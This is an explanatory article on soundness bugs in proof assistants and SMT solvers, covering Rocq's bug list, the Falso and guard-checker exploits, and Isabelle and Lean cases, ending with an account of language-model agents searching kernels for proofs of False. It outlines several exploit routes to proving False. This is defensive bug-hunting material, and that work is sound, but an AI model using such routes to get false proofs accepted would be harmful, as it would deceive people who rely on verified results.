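# Soundness bugs in proof assistants, SMT solvers and program verifiers

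## What these tools check and how they can be wrong

Proof assistants, SMT solvers and program verifiers are programs that check reasoning. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check theorems down to the smallest logical step. Engineers use solvers and verifiers to show that a parser, a cryptographic library or a hardware design cannot misbehave in some specified way. A proof covers all possible inputs, while testing covers only the ones someone tried, so people rely on these tools where a mistake would have serious consequences. But the tools are software too, some of it large and fast-changing, and they have bugs, the worst of which make a tool accept something false.

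### A proof, a formula and a program

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write formal proofs that the program checks. Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light are well-known examples. The part that decides whether to accept a proof is the kernel. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author claims for it. Lean's tutorial has a small case. Given a proof `h` of "p and q", this expression proves "q and p":

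```
And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

`And.right h` takes the right half of `h`, which is a proof of q, and `And.left h` takes the left half, which is a proof of p. `And.intro` joins two proofs into a proof of "the first and the second". The whole expression has the type "q and p", which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts it. If the author had swapped the halves, the type would be "p and q" and the kernel would reject the proof.

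Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. Users mostly write tactics, which are commands that break a goal into simpler goals or search for a proof. The tactics then build the expression that goes to the kernel. Tactics are one kind of metaprogram, which is code that runs inside a proof assistant and builds or changes definitions and proofs.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The formula can involve numbers, strings, arrays and other kinds of data. Two of the best-known solvers are Z3, developed at Microsoft, and cvc5, formerly CVC4. Given "x is an integer, x > 10 and x < 12", a solver answers "sat" and supplies the assignment x = 11, called a model. If x < 12 is changed to x < 11, no integer fits and the solver answers "unsat". A solver can also answer "unknown" when it cannot decide.

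To prove a statement with an SMT solver, one gives the solver the statement's negation and checks that no assignment satisfies it. *Propositional Logic*, a page of Microsoft's guide to Z3, does this for the statement that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. The negation is true only if both implications hold while p is true and r is false. But if both implications hold and p is true, then q is true and so is r, so no assignment satisfies the negation. Z3 returns "unsat", which proves the original statement.

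A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification, often by sending formulas to an SMT solver. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, starts from a function for absolute values, which one can write like this:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  if x >= 0 { y := x; } else { y := -x; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires the result to be non-negative for every x. The program has two paths, and each yields a formula describing a failure. The first is x < 0, y = −x and y < 0. The second is x ≥ 0, y = x and y < 0. Neither formula has a solution, so the solver returns "unsat" for both and the verifier accepts the method. In practice, according to Dafny's manual, the tool turns the program into verification conditions and checks them with Boogie, an intermediate system, and an SMT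 solver, typically Z3.

### Soundness and completeness

A checking tool is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it accepts everything it should. A soundness bug makes the tool give a wrong definite answer, and the harmful kind makes it accept something false. A completeness bug makes it reject, or fail to decide, something it should accept.

A tool can fail to prove a true claim or to reach an answer without having a bug. With the specification above, Dafny rejects the true claim that `Abs(3)` equals 3 because it reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its body. The designers chose this to keep verification fast. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) count a solver's "unknown" as a bug only if the formula belongs to a decidable class, meaning one for which some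 method always reaches an answer.

Some tools are unsound on purpose. ESC/Java, a verifier for Java programs, by default follows each loop for at most three rounds, so it misses any error that shows up only in later rounds. *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (2012) explains that ESC/Java's designers accepted this to spare programmers false alarms. Users can allow for a known limit like this one, but not for a soundness bug that nobody has found yet.

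### Why one contradiction is enough

Suppose a proof assistant has accepted both a statement A and its negation. It can then be used to prove any statement B. "A or B" follows from A, and B follows from "A or B" and the negation of A.

Lean has this rule built in. `False` is a proposition that has no proofs of its own, "not p" is shorthand for "p implies `False`", and the rule `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything. Lean's tutorial demonstrates it in two lines, first by simply assuming a proof of `False`:

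```
axiom unsound : False
theorem ex : 1 = 0 := False.elim unsound
```

The second line would work just as well with the Riemann hypothesis, or its negation, in place of 1 = 0. This is why people who look for soundness bugs in proof assistants usually try to prove False. Such a proof is indisputably wrong, and every other false theorem can be derived from it. The theorems already in the tool's libraries may still be true, and proofs that don't use the faulty feature are as good as before. But users can no longer conclude that a theorem is true just because the tool accepted its proof. They also have to look at how the proof works, which is a serious problem if the proof is a million lines long or comes from someone with a reason to cheat.

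### The direction of error

For solvers, it matters a great deal which way the answer is wrong. Suppose that a programmer forgets the minus sign in `Abs`, so that the method returns x even when x is negative. The conditions for a failure on that path are now x < 0, y = x and y < 0, and x = −1 satisfies them. A correct solver answers "sat" and the verifier reports an error. A solver that wrongly answers "unsat" lets through a method that gives −1 as an absolute value. Mansur and colleagues sort wrong results along these lines:

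| The formula is really | The solver's result | What happens in a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsat | A faulty program can pass |
| unsatisfiable | sat | A correct program raises a false alarm |
| either | unknown | A correct program can fail to verify |
| either | crash | There is no verdict |

They use the word "critical" only for the top row. They point out that, besides the damage it does, a wrong "unsat" is much harder to catch than a wrong "sat". When a solver answers "sat", it normally supplies a model, which anyone can check by putting its values into the formula. An "unsat" answer gives users nothing to check unless the solver also writes a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate, simpler program can check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, notes that security analyses often state their best results in this negative form, such as that no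 attack on the protocol exists or that the hardware has no timing leak. A wrong "unsat" in such an analysis falsely rules out the attack or leak it was meant to find.

Which wrong answer from a solver does harm depends on how one uses the solver. Tools that generate test cases look for inputs that reach a given line of code, and a wrong "unsat" makes them skip inputs that would have exposed an error. If an engineer instead wants a configuration that satisfies a list of constraints, a wrong "sat" does the harm, though trying out the configuration will still reveal the mistake. In proof assistants, the dangerous error is accepting a bad proof, since rejecting a good one only wastes its author's time.

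### Keeping the trusted part small

The trusted computing base of a tool is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the tool's verdict to be reliable. It can be very large. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts a function if the solver Z3 returns "unsat" for every query generated from it. Its users therefore trust both Z3 and the translation of the program into queries, which passes through two intermediate languages. Philipp describes the solver and the translation as "two large and fast-moving code bases".

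Proof assistants can rely on much less trusted code, because finding a proof is hard and checking one is comparatively easy. A tactic can be complicated and buggy without making the system unsound, provided that a small, carefully written piece of code checks its work before the result is accepted as a theorem. There are two classic ways to arrange this.

Stanford LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner built in 1972, ran short of memory because it stored whole proofs on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes M. J. C. Gordon, who later built the HOL proof assistant on LCF, comparing this to a lecturer rubbing out earlier parts of a proof to make space on a small blackboard. To make this safe, Milner used the programming language's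 type system. Theorems have a special type, `thm`, and only the functions that implement the logic's axioms and inference rules can create values of this type. Other code can call these functions in any order but cannot forge a theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light still use this approach, called the LCF design.

Harrison (2005), in *The LCF approach to proof*, fits a complete kernel of this sort for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", onto a few slides. One of its functions, `modusponens`, takes two theorems. If one has the form "a implies b" and the other is exactly a, it returns the theorem b, and otherwise it fails. Two further functions produce the following axioms for any formulas a, b and c:

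- K: a → (b → a)
- S: (a → (b → c)) → ((a → b) → (a → c))

Even "p implies p" takes some work from here:

1. p → ((p → p) → p), from K.
2. (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), from S.
3. (p → (p → p)) → (p → p), by `modusponens` on lines 2 and 1.
4. p → (p → p), from K.
5. p → p, by `modusponens` on lines 3 and 4.

Harrison packs these steps into a new function, which users can call as if it were a basic rule, and builds larger functions on top of it. A mistake in such a function can make it fail or return an unintended theorem, but it cannot make it return a non-theorem, because every value of type `thm` has come through the kernel. Real kernels of this design can be small. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) puts HOL Light's at several hundred lines.

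The other approach is to keep the proof. The tool stores each proof in full as a proof object, like the small `And.intro` expression above, and a separate program can recheck it step by step. This is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, and the idea is that a small checker should be enough to guarantee that the proofs are right. Rocq and Lean follow this pattern. Sceptics need not trust the tool, because they can write their own checker and trust only that and the logic. An LCF kernel, by contrast, leaves no record that an outsider could recheck. Proof objects take up a lot of memory, but Paulson, who helped to develop LCF and clearly favours it, observes that Rocq users have many tricks for keeping them small.

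Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Harrison lists Coq among the systems that use Milner's idea, and *QED at Large* (2020) counts Lean in the LCF family, but Paulson insists that the LCF design is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. He thinks the confusion arises because Edinburgh LCF also introduced tactics, which nearly every later system copied.

### Four sources of false acceptance

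A false acceptance is any case in which a checking process passes a claim that is not true or not proved, whatever the cause. A small kernel removes many causes but not all. Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the strictest of which runs several independently written kernels. Even that check depends on assumptions that can fail separately. Those the manual lists include that the logic is sound, that no bug is common to all the checkers, that the surrounding software is secure, and that the theorem's statement has been read correctly.

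If the logic is inconsistent, a proof of False exists and even a kernel without bugs will accept it. There is good evidence that Lean's logic is consistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites an earlier proof that it is, provided that standard set theory is consistent when extended with some very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. The proof does not directly cover Lean 4, whose developers have since extended the logic. Users can also introduce a contradiction by declaring axioms, and the axioms of two libraries may contradict each other even if each library is consistent on its own. Both Lean and Rocq have a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

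A sound logic can still have a faulty implementation, and one missing check can be enough. One axiom in Harrison's kernel is "p implies that p holds for all x", and the code first tests that p does not depend on x. Without that test, the kernel would accept "if x = 0, then every x is 0". Setting x to 0 would then prove that everything equals 0, which is a proof of False in any theory where 0 and 1 differ. Real kernels contain many such side conditions, along with shortcuts for speed. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history, but that the developers introduced some when they extended the kernel for Lean 4. SMT solvers have far more code where such bugs can occur.

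Faults outside the kernel can have the same effect. A verifier can mistranslate a program into formulas that are truly unsatisfiable but do not describe the program. In a proof assistant, a metaprogram may add a theorem to the list of accepted results without sending it to the kernel, or a proof that looks finished may depend on a lemma that someone left unproved. In the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one participant explains that the component that fills in details the user left out is in theory outside the trusted computing base. But it shares memory with the kernel, so a memory error there can corrupt the kernel, and in practice the component must be trusted too.

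Finally, a correct proof may prove the wrong statement. The specification of `Abs` requires only that the result is not negative, so a method whose whole body is `y := 0` also meets it, as Dafny's guide points out. A stronger specification, which also requires the result to equal x or −x, rules that out. A precondition that no input can meet is worse because it lets any body pass, for the same reason that a proof of False proves everything. Even a good specification can mislead if what appears on screen differs from what the kernel checked. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, warns of look-alike characters that hide a changed definition, and of definitions altered so deep in a library that no referee will look there. Mathematicians usually know in advance what a theorem ought to say, so Paulson considers the danger smaller for them than for those who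 model real systems. Paulson's example is computer security, where authors have often set up their models in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted.

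## What developers' own bug records show about proof assistants

Some developers of proof assistants publish the soundness bugs that they and their users find. Rocq's developers keep the most systematic record. For the other systems, the evidence is scattered across release notes, mailing lists and chat forums, so the bugs are hard to count, though some individual cases are easy to follow in detail.

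### Rocq's list of critical bugs

The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, distribute a file named *critical-bugs.md* with the system. It lists critical bugs found since version 8.0 (2004). A typical entry gives the faulty component, the versions affected, the person who found the bug and the risk that a user will run into it. Many entries also point to a file that exploits the bug. The copy that came with version 8.20.0 in 2024 lists 56 bugs. The developers had fixed 50 of them, including one that probably nobody could have exploited, and six were still open.

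Here are the 49 by component. The file spreads the termination bugs over three headings, and the table brings them together.

| Component | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | 19 |
| Universes | 7 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Termination check | 5 |
| Library axioms that clashed with the logic or the code | 5 |
| Other | 8 |

Rocq's kernel uses evaluators because it often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same result, as "2 + 2" and "4" do. It has three of them. The basic one evaluates an expression lazily, one step at a time. The virtual machine first compiles the expression to byte-code, and the native evaluator translates it into OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, and compiles that to machine code. These last two are faster and make proofs by heavy computation practical, but 15 of the 19 bugs affected only them. In one case, the native evaluator turned the name `α` into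 `__U03b1_`, which a user could also choose as a name. The evaluator could then treat two different definitions as one, which let a user make True and False the same.

Rocq uses universes to prevent paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. Every type has a level, and a type that ranges over all the types of one level must have a higher level itself. Rocq works out the levels by collecting inequalities between them as it reads definitions. In most of the universe bugs, and several of the module bugs, some inequality was missing. A module is a package of definitions, and Rocq could lose inequalities when it compared a module with its interface or saved it to disk.

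Some of these bugs went unfixed for more than a decade. On 23 May 2006 a developer added template polymorphism, which lets Rocq pick a suitable universe level each time someone uses a type such as "list". Four entries trace back to this feature. The developers fixed them in October 2011, January 2014, August 2019 and November 2019, and the 2019 fixes dealt with more general forms of the 2011 problem. A fault in the module checks probably dates from version 7.4 (2003) and survived until 2022. The Sets library was inconsistent from its introduction in the 1990s until 2014, because one of its axioms clashed with the termination check. Other bugs were short-lived. Version 8.13 introduced four involving floating-point numbers and arrays, and the developers had fixed two of them by version 8.13.2.

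The risk ratings mostly estimate how likely a user is to trigger a bug by accident. For 14 of the 49 fixed bugs, the developers left the rating blank or entered a question mark. They rate many of the others as unlikely, often because an exploit needs a plugin or a specially crafted file, but they rate a few very high. On 32-bit machines, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 got long multiplication wrong, so every computation with Rocq's library for big numbers was wrong too. From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, a span of almost seven years, the native evaluator compared the wrong parts of function types. The developers rate that risk as "systematic", meaning that the fault occurred whenever a proof took this path, though it seems that hardly any proofs did.

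A second program, `coqchk`, rechecks compiled Rocq files. Of the 49 bugs, 23 did not affect it, mainly because it has neither of the fast evaluators. The developer Enrico Tassi found a bug by running `coqchk` on a large mathematical library.

### The "Falso" bug

In March 2015 Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found a proof of False that used `vm_compute`, the command that calls the virtual machine. Claret packaged it as "Falso", a joke proof system in which everything is provable.

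A data type in Rocq has a list of constructors, which are the basic ways to make a value of that type. A type for the days of the week would have seven. The virtual machine went wrong on types with more than 256 constructors (Claret puts the limit at 255), and 256 is the number of different values that fit into a byte. Past that point it could treat two different constructors as the same. A collision like this leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

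1. Define a type so large that two of its constructors, A and B, collide.
2. Define a function f that returns the proposition True for A and the proposition False for everything else.
3. Ask the virtual machine to evaluate f(B). It takes B for A and returns True.
4. Offer the trivial proof of True as a proof of f(B). The kernel accepts it, because the two propositions appear to be equal.
5. By its definition, f(B) is False, so this is a proof of False.

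With Claret's package loaded, a user could prove "every proposition holds" in one line. `Print Assumptions`, the command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, returned an empty list. The bug had been in every version since 8.1, released in 2007. Few people write a type with 256 constructors by hand, which is probably why nobody noticed the bug for eight years, although programs that generate Rocq code could easily produce such a type.

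### A termination bug

Rocq accepts a recursive function only if the kernel's termination check, which the developers call the guard checker, finds that the recursion must stop. Without this rule, users could prove False. For example, if Rocq allowed a function with loop(n) = loop(n) + 1, then loop(0) would be a number equal to its own successor. This contradicts a simple proof by induction that no number equals its own successor, since 0 differs from 1, and if n differs from n + 1, then n + 1 differs from n + 2.

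The check is easy when a function of k + 1 calls itself on k, because k is a smaller piece of the original argument. Useful functions often need a more permissive check. For example, a function can divide by n + 1 through repeated subtraction, so that the call on k + 1 leads to a call on k − n. This is safe because k − n is never larger than k, but the checker can only establish that by inspecting the definition of subtraction. Several people have extended the check since the 1990s to cover cases like this, and there is no exact specification of what it should accept.

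The bug with the number CVE-2026-72703 came in with one such extension, in version 8.20. It concerns functions defined inside another function. The following equations, a simplified illustration, show how it works. Here g and h are local to f:

```
f(0)     = 0
f(m + 1) = g(m, 1)

  g(p, 0)     = 0
  g(p, k + 1) = h(p + 1, k)
  h(p, k)     = f(p) + 1
```

When f calls g, it passes m, which is smaller than f's argument m + 1. If p kept that value throughout, the call f(p) inside h would be safe. A parameter that never changes is called uniform, and the checker may treat it as still being as small as it was at the start. The variable k only counts down, so that g and h look harmless on their own.

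But p does change, because g passes p + 1 to h. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the code that looks for uniform parameters inspected only the calls that a function makes to itself. Neither g nor h calls itself, so the code found no changes and classed every parameter as uniform. The checker then accepted f(p) as a call on something smaller. Working out f(1) shows the damage:

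f(1) = g(0, 1) = h(1, 0) = f(1) + 1

So f(1) equals its own successor, and False follows. The real proof needs no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` reports no assumptions.

### The vulnerability numbers of August 2026

VulnCheck, a security company, issued this bug's CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws. OSV's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* (2026) gives the date of publication as 24 August 2026. Users of the current version already had the fix by then, because it came with version 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026) announced on 30 March.

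The company published advisories on at least four other Rocq bugs, two of them also in the termination check. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes a function that passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function, which then calls it on a value that is not smaller. If the second function is an ordinary definition, the checker unfolds it and finds the call, but it missed the call when the second function was recursive. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* covers a bug in which a rewriting step between equal types corrupts the checker's record of how a type is built up. The demonstration uses two axioms, but they are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the check. In August the developers had a proposed fix but had not yet merged it.

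Another bug concerns universe checking, which users can switch off inside a module and which should come back on when the module ends. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* explains that the main setting came back on but a second copy of it stayed off. Rocq then reported that the check was active while accepting definitions that break it, and a known paradox gave a proof of False. The Linux distribution Fedora shipped Rocq 9.3.0 as its fix and, in October, closed the ticket that Vasilev had opened (*CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, 2026).

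The remaining advisory, VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, describes a bug that was already among the six open ones on the developers' list. The developers rate its risk as moderate for anyone who doesn't run `coqchk`. A user can prove False with universe checking switched off, pass the result through a module, and get a report from `Print Assumptions` that doesn't mention the disabled check.

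The new numbers don't reliably show when people found the bugs. They do show that the 2024 copy of the list was far from complete, as do the seven Rocq bugs that a search with language models found in early 2026. The termination check stands out for its recent bugs. It had five entries for the twenty years up to 2024. Rocq (2025) then announced another fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies" in version 9.1, and three more bugs followed within a year.

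### Isabelle

Isabelle's known soundness bugs make a much shorter list, and the best-known of them is also a matter of circularity. Isabelle lets users declare a constant first and define it later, with different definitions for different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this could produce a contradiction:

1. Declare a truth value c without saying what it is.
2. Define a type T whose elements are True and c. If c is true, T has one element, and if c is false, it has two.
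3. Define c as the statement "T has more than one element".

Isabelle accepted a pair of definitions in which the type T contains the values true and c, and the constant c is true exactly when T has more than one element. If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle had a check against circular definitions, but it missed this one because it did not follow dependencies from a constant through a type and back. Every inference rule in the kernel worked as intended. The developers later extended the check.

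Another bug, from 2025, was in normalisation by evaluation, Isabelle's counterpart to Rocq's fast evaluators, which evaluates an expression by translating it into the programming language ML and running it. Isabelle accepts the results as coming from an oracle, its term for a trusted source outside the kernel. A Hacker News commenter points out that it takes some care to ensure a large project uses only the oracles one trusts.

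A commenter in the same discussion tells an anecdote about Isabelle's use of several processors. Isabelle can go on to later proofs while it is still checking an earlier one, and it represents the unfinished result by a promise. The commenter had heard that in the first version, one could fulfil a promise with a proof that relied on that same promise, so a statement could be used to prove itself.

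### PVS, the HOL family, Agda and Metamath

PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI International, has no small kernel. Its users rely on powerful automatic procedures, for example for arithmetic, and PVS accepts the results of these procedures without checking them. A bug in any of these procedures can therefore produce a false theorem, and users have found such bugs since the 1990s.

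The HOL systems, which include HOL Light, have small LCF-style kernels, but they too have accepted falsehoods. In a mailing-list thread started by Schmalz, a contributor named Mark lists tricky operations like substitution among the weak points of such systems. He thinks that most HOL systems, perhaps all, have had trouble there at some stage. The classic mistake can turn a true statement into a false one. For whole numbers, the statement "for every x there is a y different from x" is true, so it holds with any number in place of x. But if a program replaces x with y without first renaming the y already in the statement, the result is "there is a y different from y", which is false.

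Agda, a proof assistant and programming language in the same tradition as Rocq, has also had problems with termination checking. Its developers use a separate label in the issue tracker for bugs that allow a proof of False. One source of trouble is sized types, which attach a size to data so that the termination checker can check that it shrinks. Sized types include an infinite size that counts as smaller than itself, so a function can pass the check and still run forever. Agda's safe mode now rejects sized types.

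Metamath is the simplest of these systems. A Metamath checker does little more than substitute strings for symbols and compare the results, so many people have written one. Even so, a commenter on Hacker News reports finding soundness bugs in a couple of the major checkers. The commenter explains that few people use Metamath and even fewer read the checkers' code.

### Lean before July 2026

Carneiro, as mentioned above, found no record of a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 had one while it was still in development, and it is unusually easy to follow. In January 2021 a user posted this proof on Lean Zulip (2021), the Lean community's chat forum:

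```
theorem proofOfFalse : False :=
  Nat.oneNeZero (Eq.trans (Eq.symm (Nat.modZero 1)) rfl)
```

Lean defines the remainder of x divided by 0 as x, so the theorem `Nat.modZero 1` states that 1 mod 0 equals 1. To save time, Lean computed remainders with a C routine instead of the definition, and that routine returned 0 when the divisor was zero. The term `rfl` proves an equation by evaluating both sides, so it proved that 1 mod 0 equals 0. `Eq.trans` combines the two equations to give 1 = 0, and `Nat.oneNeZero`, the theorem that 1 is not 0, turns this into a proof of False. Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms and accepted it even at the strictest trust level. Carneiro found the same mistake in the separate routines for large numbers and integers.

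Lean's kernel has built-in code for addition, multiplication, powers and several other operations on natural numbers, because computing with large numbers from the definitions would be too slow. For the largest numbers it uses GMP, a widely used arithmetic library. When someone asked on Lean Zulip (2025) whether a flaw in GMP could lead to a proof of False, the developer Henrik Böving replied that it might, at least in the official kernel. Another checker, nanoda, uses a different arithmetic library and could still reject such a proof, unless both libraries had the same bug.

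In January 2026, participants on Lean Zulip (2026) discussed an exploit that used the built-in numbers to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. One had expected a clever memory trick and was surprised at how easy the exploit was. Another argued that the developers should either make the code for these numbers robust or remove it from the kernel. A later release of Lean limited the size of a number in the kernel to 128 megabytes, though users can raise the limit. This keeps the arithmetic in a range where GMP has had plenty of use.

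Lean users can also prove theorems with `native_decide`, which compiles a computation to machine code and accepts the answer. *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, a thread started by Rute (2025), collected several ways to derive a contradiction with it. Most involve a user-supplied replacement function that runs in place of the original but need not agree with it. In these cases the user gets a warning, because a theorem proved by `native_decide` has an extra axiom in its list of assumptions.

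### What can be read off a list

Rocq's bug list shows that its kernel and the code around it have had at least 56 serious faults. The true number is higher, because people have found more since 2024, and the list mentions further bugs from beta versions and others from early releases that nobody ever analysed. The list also shows which parts of the system have gone wrong repeatedly. A cautious user can do without `vm_compute` and `native_compute`, and doing so would have avoided a large share of the recorded bugs.

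The figures for how long bugs stay hidden cover only bugs that someone has found. A bug introduced into Rocq in 2006 and still undiscovered would not appear in them, so the typical lifetime is longer than the entries suggest. This matters most for recent features, whose bugs have had little time to be found.

A list of this kind can't show how likely a given theorem is to be false, because that depends on how many proofs ran through the faulty code and how many of them would have failed a correct check. None of the Rocq entries mentions a published theorem that had to be withdrawn. In the thread with Schmalz, Paulson says that he has "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", though he has seen many spoilt by bad models and wrong axioms. That is one expert's experience, but it fits the developers' view that most of these bugs are hard to trigger by accident. An exploit needs strange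 definitions that an honest mathematician will rarely write. A rating of "unlikely by chance" therefore offers little assurance against someone who looks for such definitions in order to get a false result accepted.

### Does a small kernel explain the difference?

Paulson sees Isabelle's shorter list as evidence for the LCF design, in which only a small kernel can create theorems. He returned to the subject in July 2026, after a bug in Lean's handling of nested data types led to a false proof. Lean (2026) fixed the bug that month. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* he concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that somebody might find a monstrous one tomorrow, but he thinks other systems put far too much into the part that everyone must trust.

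Readers of Paulson's post on Hacker News explain why Lean and Rocq need larger kernels than HOL Light's, which is a few hundred lines long. HOL Light's kernel does almost no evaluation, so users must build computations out of basic inferences. Lean and Rocq run recursive functions inside the kernel, which therefore also has to check that those functions terminate and that their data types make sense. They work this way partly because their users want proofs to contain programs that can run, though another reader objects that hardly anyone extracts programs from proofs.

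Rocq's own list supports this argument well. Evaluators, universes, modules and the termination check account for 36 of the 49 fixed bugs, and HOL Light's kernel has none of these features. Lean's history also supports it, since its soundness bugs came with the kernel extensions for Lean 4.

But this is an argument for leaving features out of the kernel, not for the LCF design. Lean 3 was not an LCF system and had a clean record. Isabelle is one, but it accepted the definitions of 2015 because inference rules cannot check definitions for circularity. The kernels' boundaries also distort the comparison. A fault in a fast evaluator counts as a kernel bug in Rocq, whereas the similar Isabelle fault of 2025 was in an oracle, and a Lean compiler error reached through `native_decide` shows up as an extra axiom. A count of kernel bugs alone will therefore be higher for Rocq even if all three evaluators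 are equally unreliable. The Isabelle and Lean designs still have a practical advantage, because users can find out that they have relied on the evaluator.

Having few users explains Isabelle's short list of bugs less well than it explains Metamath's. The Hacker News reader who found the Metamath bugs warns against comparing systems by their reported bugs, because more users exercise more features and more readers of the source find more holes. One commenter points out in reply that the LCF systems are among the oldest and most widely used, and cites 260,000 lines of Isabelle proof that Amazon had announced for part of its cloud service. Heavy use still doesn't prove that a system has few bugs, because ordinary proofs tend to go through the same heavily used parts of a kernel, and the bugs on Rocq's list were mostly elsewhere.

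Reporting habits certainly account for some of the gap. In a thread about the circular definitions, Makarius, one of Isabelle's developers, complained that since the summer of 2014 there had been rumours and private e-mails that Isabelle/HOL was inconsistent. On Coq's mailing list, by contrast, he saw people routinely discuss "genuine logical breakdowns without much excitement". A community that treats such bugs as routine and records each one will have a longer list than one that finds them embarrassing.

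The number of bugs on a list also depends on who is looking for them. Four people, Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond, found or helped to find 37 of the 56 bugs on Rocq's list. Gilbert's name alone is on 13. If these four had worked on Isabelle instead, the two lists might look different. Small kernels probably do prevent bugs, given how many of Rocq's were in features that HOL Light's kernel lacks. But the lists can't show how much of the gap is due to kernel size, because nobody spent the same effort on each system.

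## Searching proof kernels for bugs with language models

If the number of known soundness bugs depends on who is looking, language models could increase it for every system. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the kernels of Rocq and Lean for soundness bugs. The model found seven bugs in Rocq that allowed a proof of False, and none in Lean's official kernel. By July, a newer model had helped find one in Lean's official kernel.

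### How the search worked

Stérin reused the set-up of an experiment from the month before. In that experiment, reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026), the model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof about Turing machines with four states. It had no special tools or instruction files, only a virtual machine on which it could run Rocq and Lean from the command line. Stérin was impressed that it could work alone for tens of hours and still make progress towards the end. The model estimated that the Turing machine run cost about $234, for 949 requests and some 105 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Nearly all of these tokens were earlier parts of the conversation that it reread at each step. Stérin wasn't sure the estimate was right.

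Stérin ran several copies of the model as a team of agents for about 72 hours. Stérin gave the team lists of past bugs and hints from experts, and asked it for proofs of False.

Searching proof kernels for bugs is a good task for a language model because anyone can check the result. When a model reviews code and reports a possible bug, a person has to work out whether the bug is real, and many such reports are wrong. Checking a proof of False takes much less judgement, because if the kernel accepts the file and lists no axioms or disabled checks, there is a bug. The agents can run this test themselves, so they can try many ideas without a person checking each one.

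What the model saw in training also matters less, because if the current version of Rocq accepts a proof of False, the bug is real wherever the idea came from. The lists of past bugs were meant to give the model ideas. In the February discussion, one user objected that the model had probably seen the published proof about Turing machines. Stérin agreed, and said that in early runs the model had even gone online for help when stuck.

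The results differed a great deal between the four targets:

| Target | Written in | Bugs that gave a proof of False |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | OCaml | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 2 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 1 |

The last two are independent checkers, which recheck proofs that Lean's official kernel has already accepted. Lean (2026) lists them among several alternative kernels and encourages people to write more, since when two kernels disagree, one of them has a bug. A false proof that only nanoda accepts does little harm, because the official kernel still rejects it. But nanoda might also accept a false proof that the official kernel has wrongly accepted, and so fail to catch the mistake.

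The model also found bugs that did not yield a proof of False. These are harder to judge, and the model's own severity ratings were unreliable because some were too low. A user who reads only the findings that a model marks as serious can therefore miss a soundness bug.

### The bugs in Rocq

At least two of the bugs appear to have been in the termination check. VulnCheck credits Stérin and the security researcher Jonathan Brossard with the bug in functions defined inside another function, explained in the previous section. In the other bug credited to Stérin, a function passes itself as an argument to a second recursive function. VulnCheck lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected by this bug, so it may be much older than the first. Rocq has had a termination check since 1994.

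The second bug leads to a contradiction by a different route from the first, which made a number equal to its own successor. It lets a user define a proposition N that is equal to its own negation, like the sentence "this sentence is false". The contradiction then takes three steps:

1. Suppose N has a proof. Because N and "not N" are the same proposition, this is also a proof of "not N", and the two together give a contradiction.
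2. So N leads to a contradiction, which is exactly what "not N" means. Step 1 is therefore a proof of "not N".
3. But a proof of "not N" is also a proof of N. Now both have proofs and nothing is left as an assumption, so False follows.

Rocq's termination check exists partly to keep such propositions out.

The developers fixed both bugs in version 9.2.0, released in the same month as the search. The fixes took longer to reach some users. In Red Hat's (2026) ticket for the second bug, the notice of a Fedora update is dated 3 October, six months after the release.

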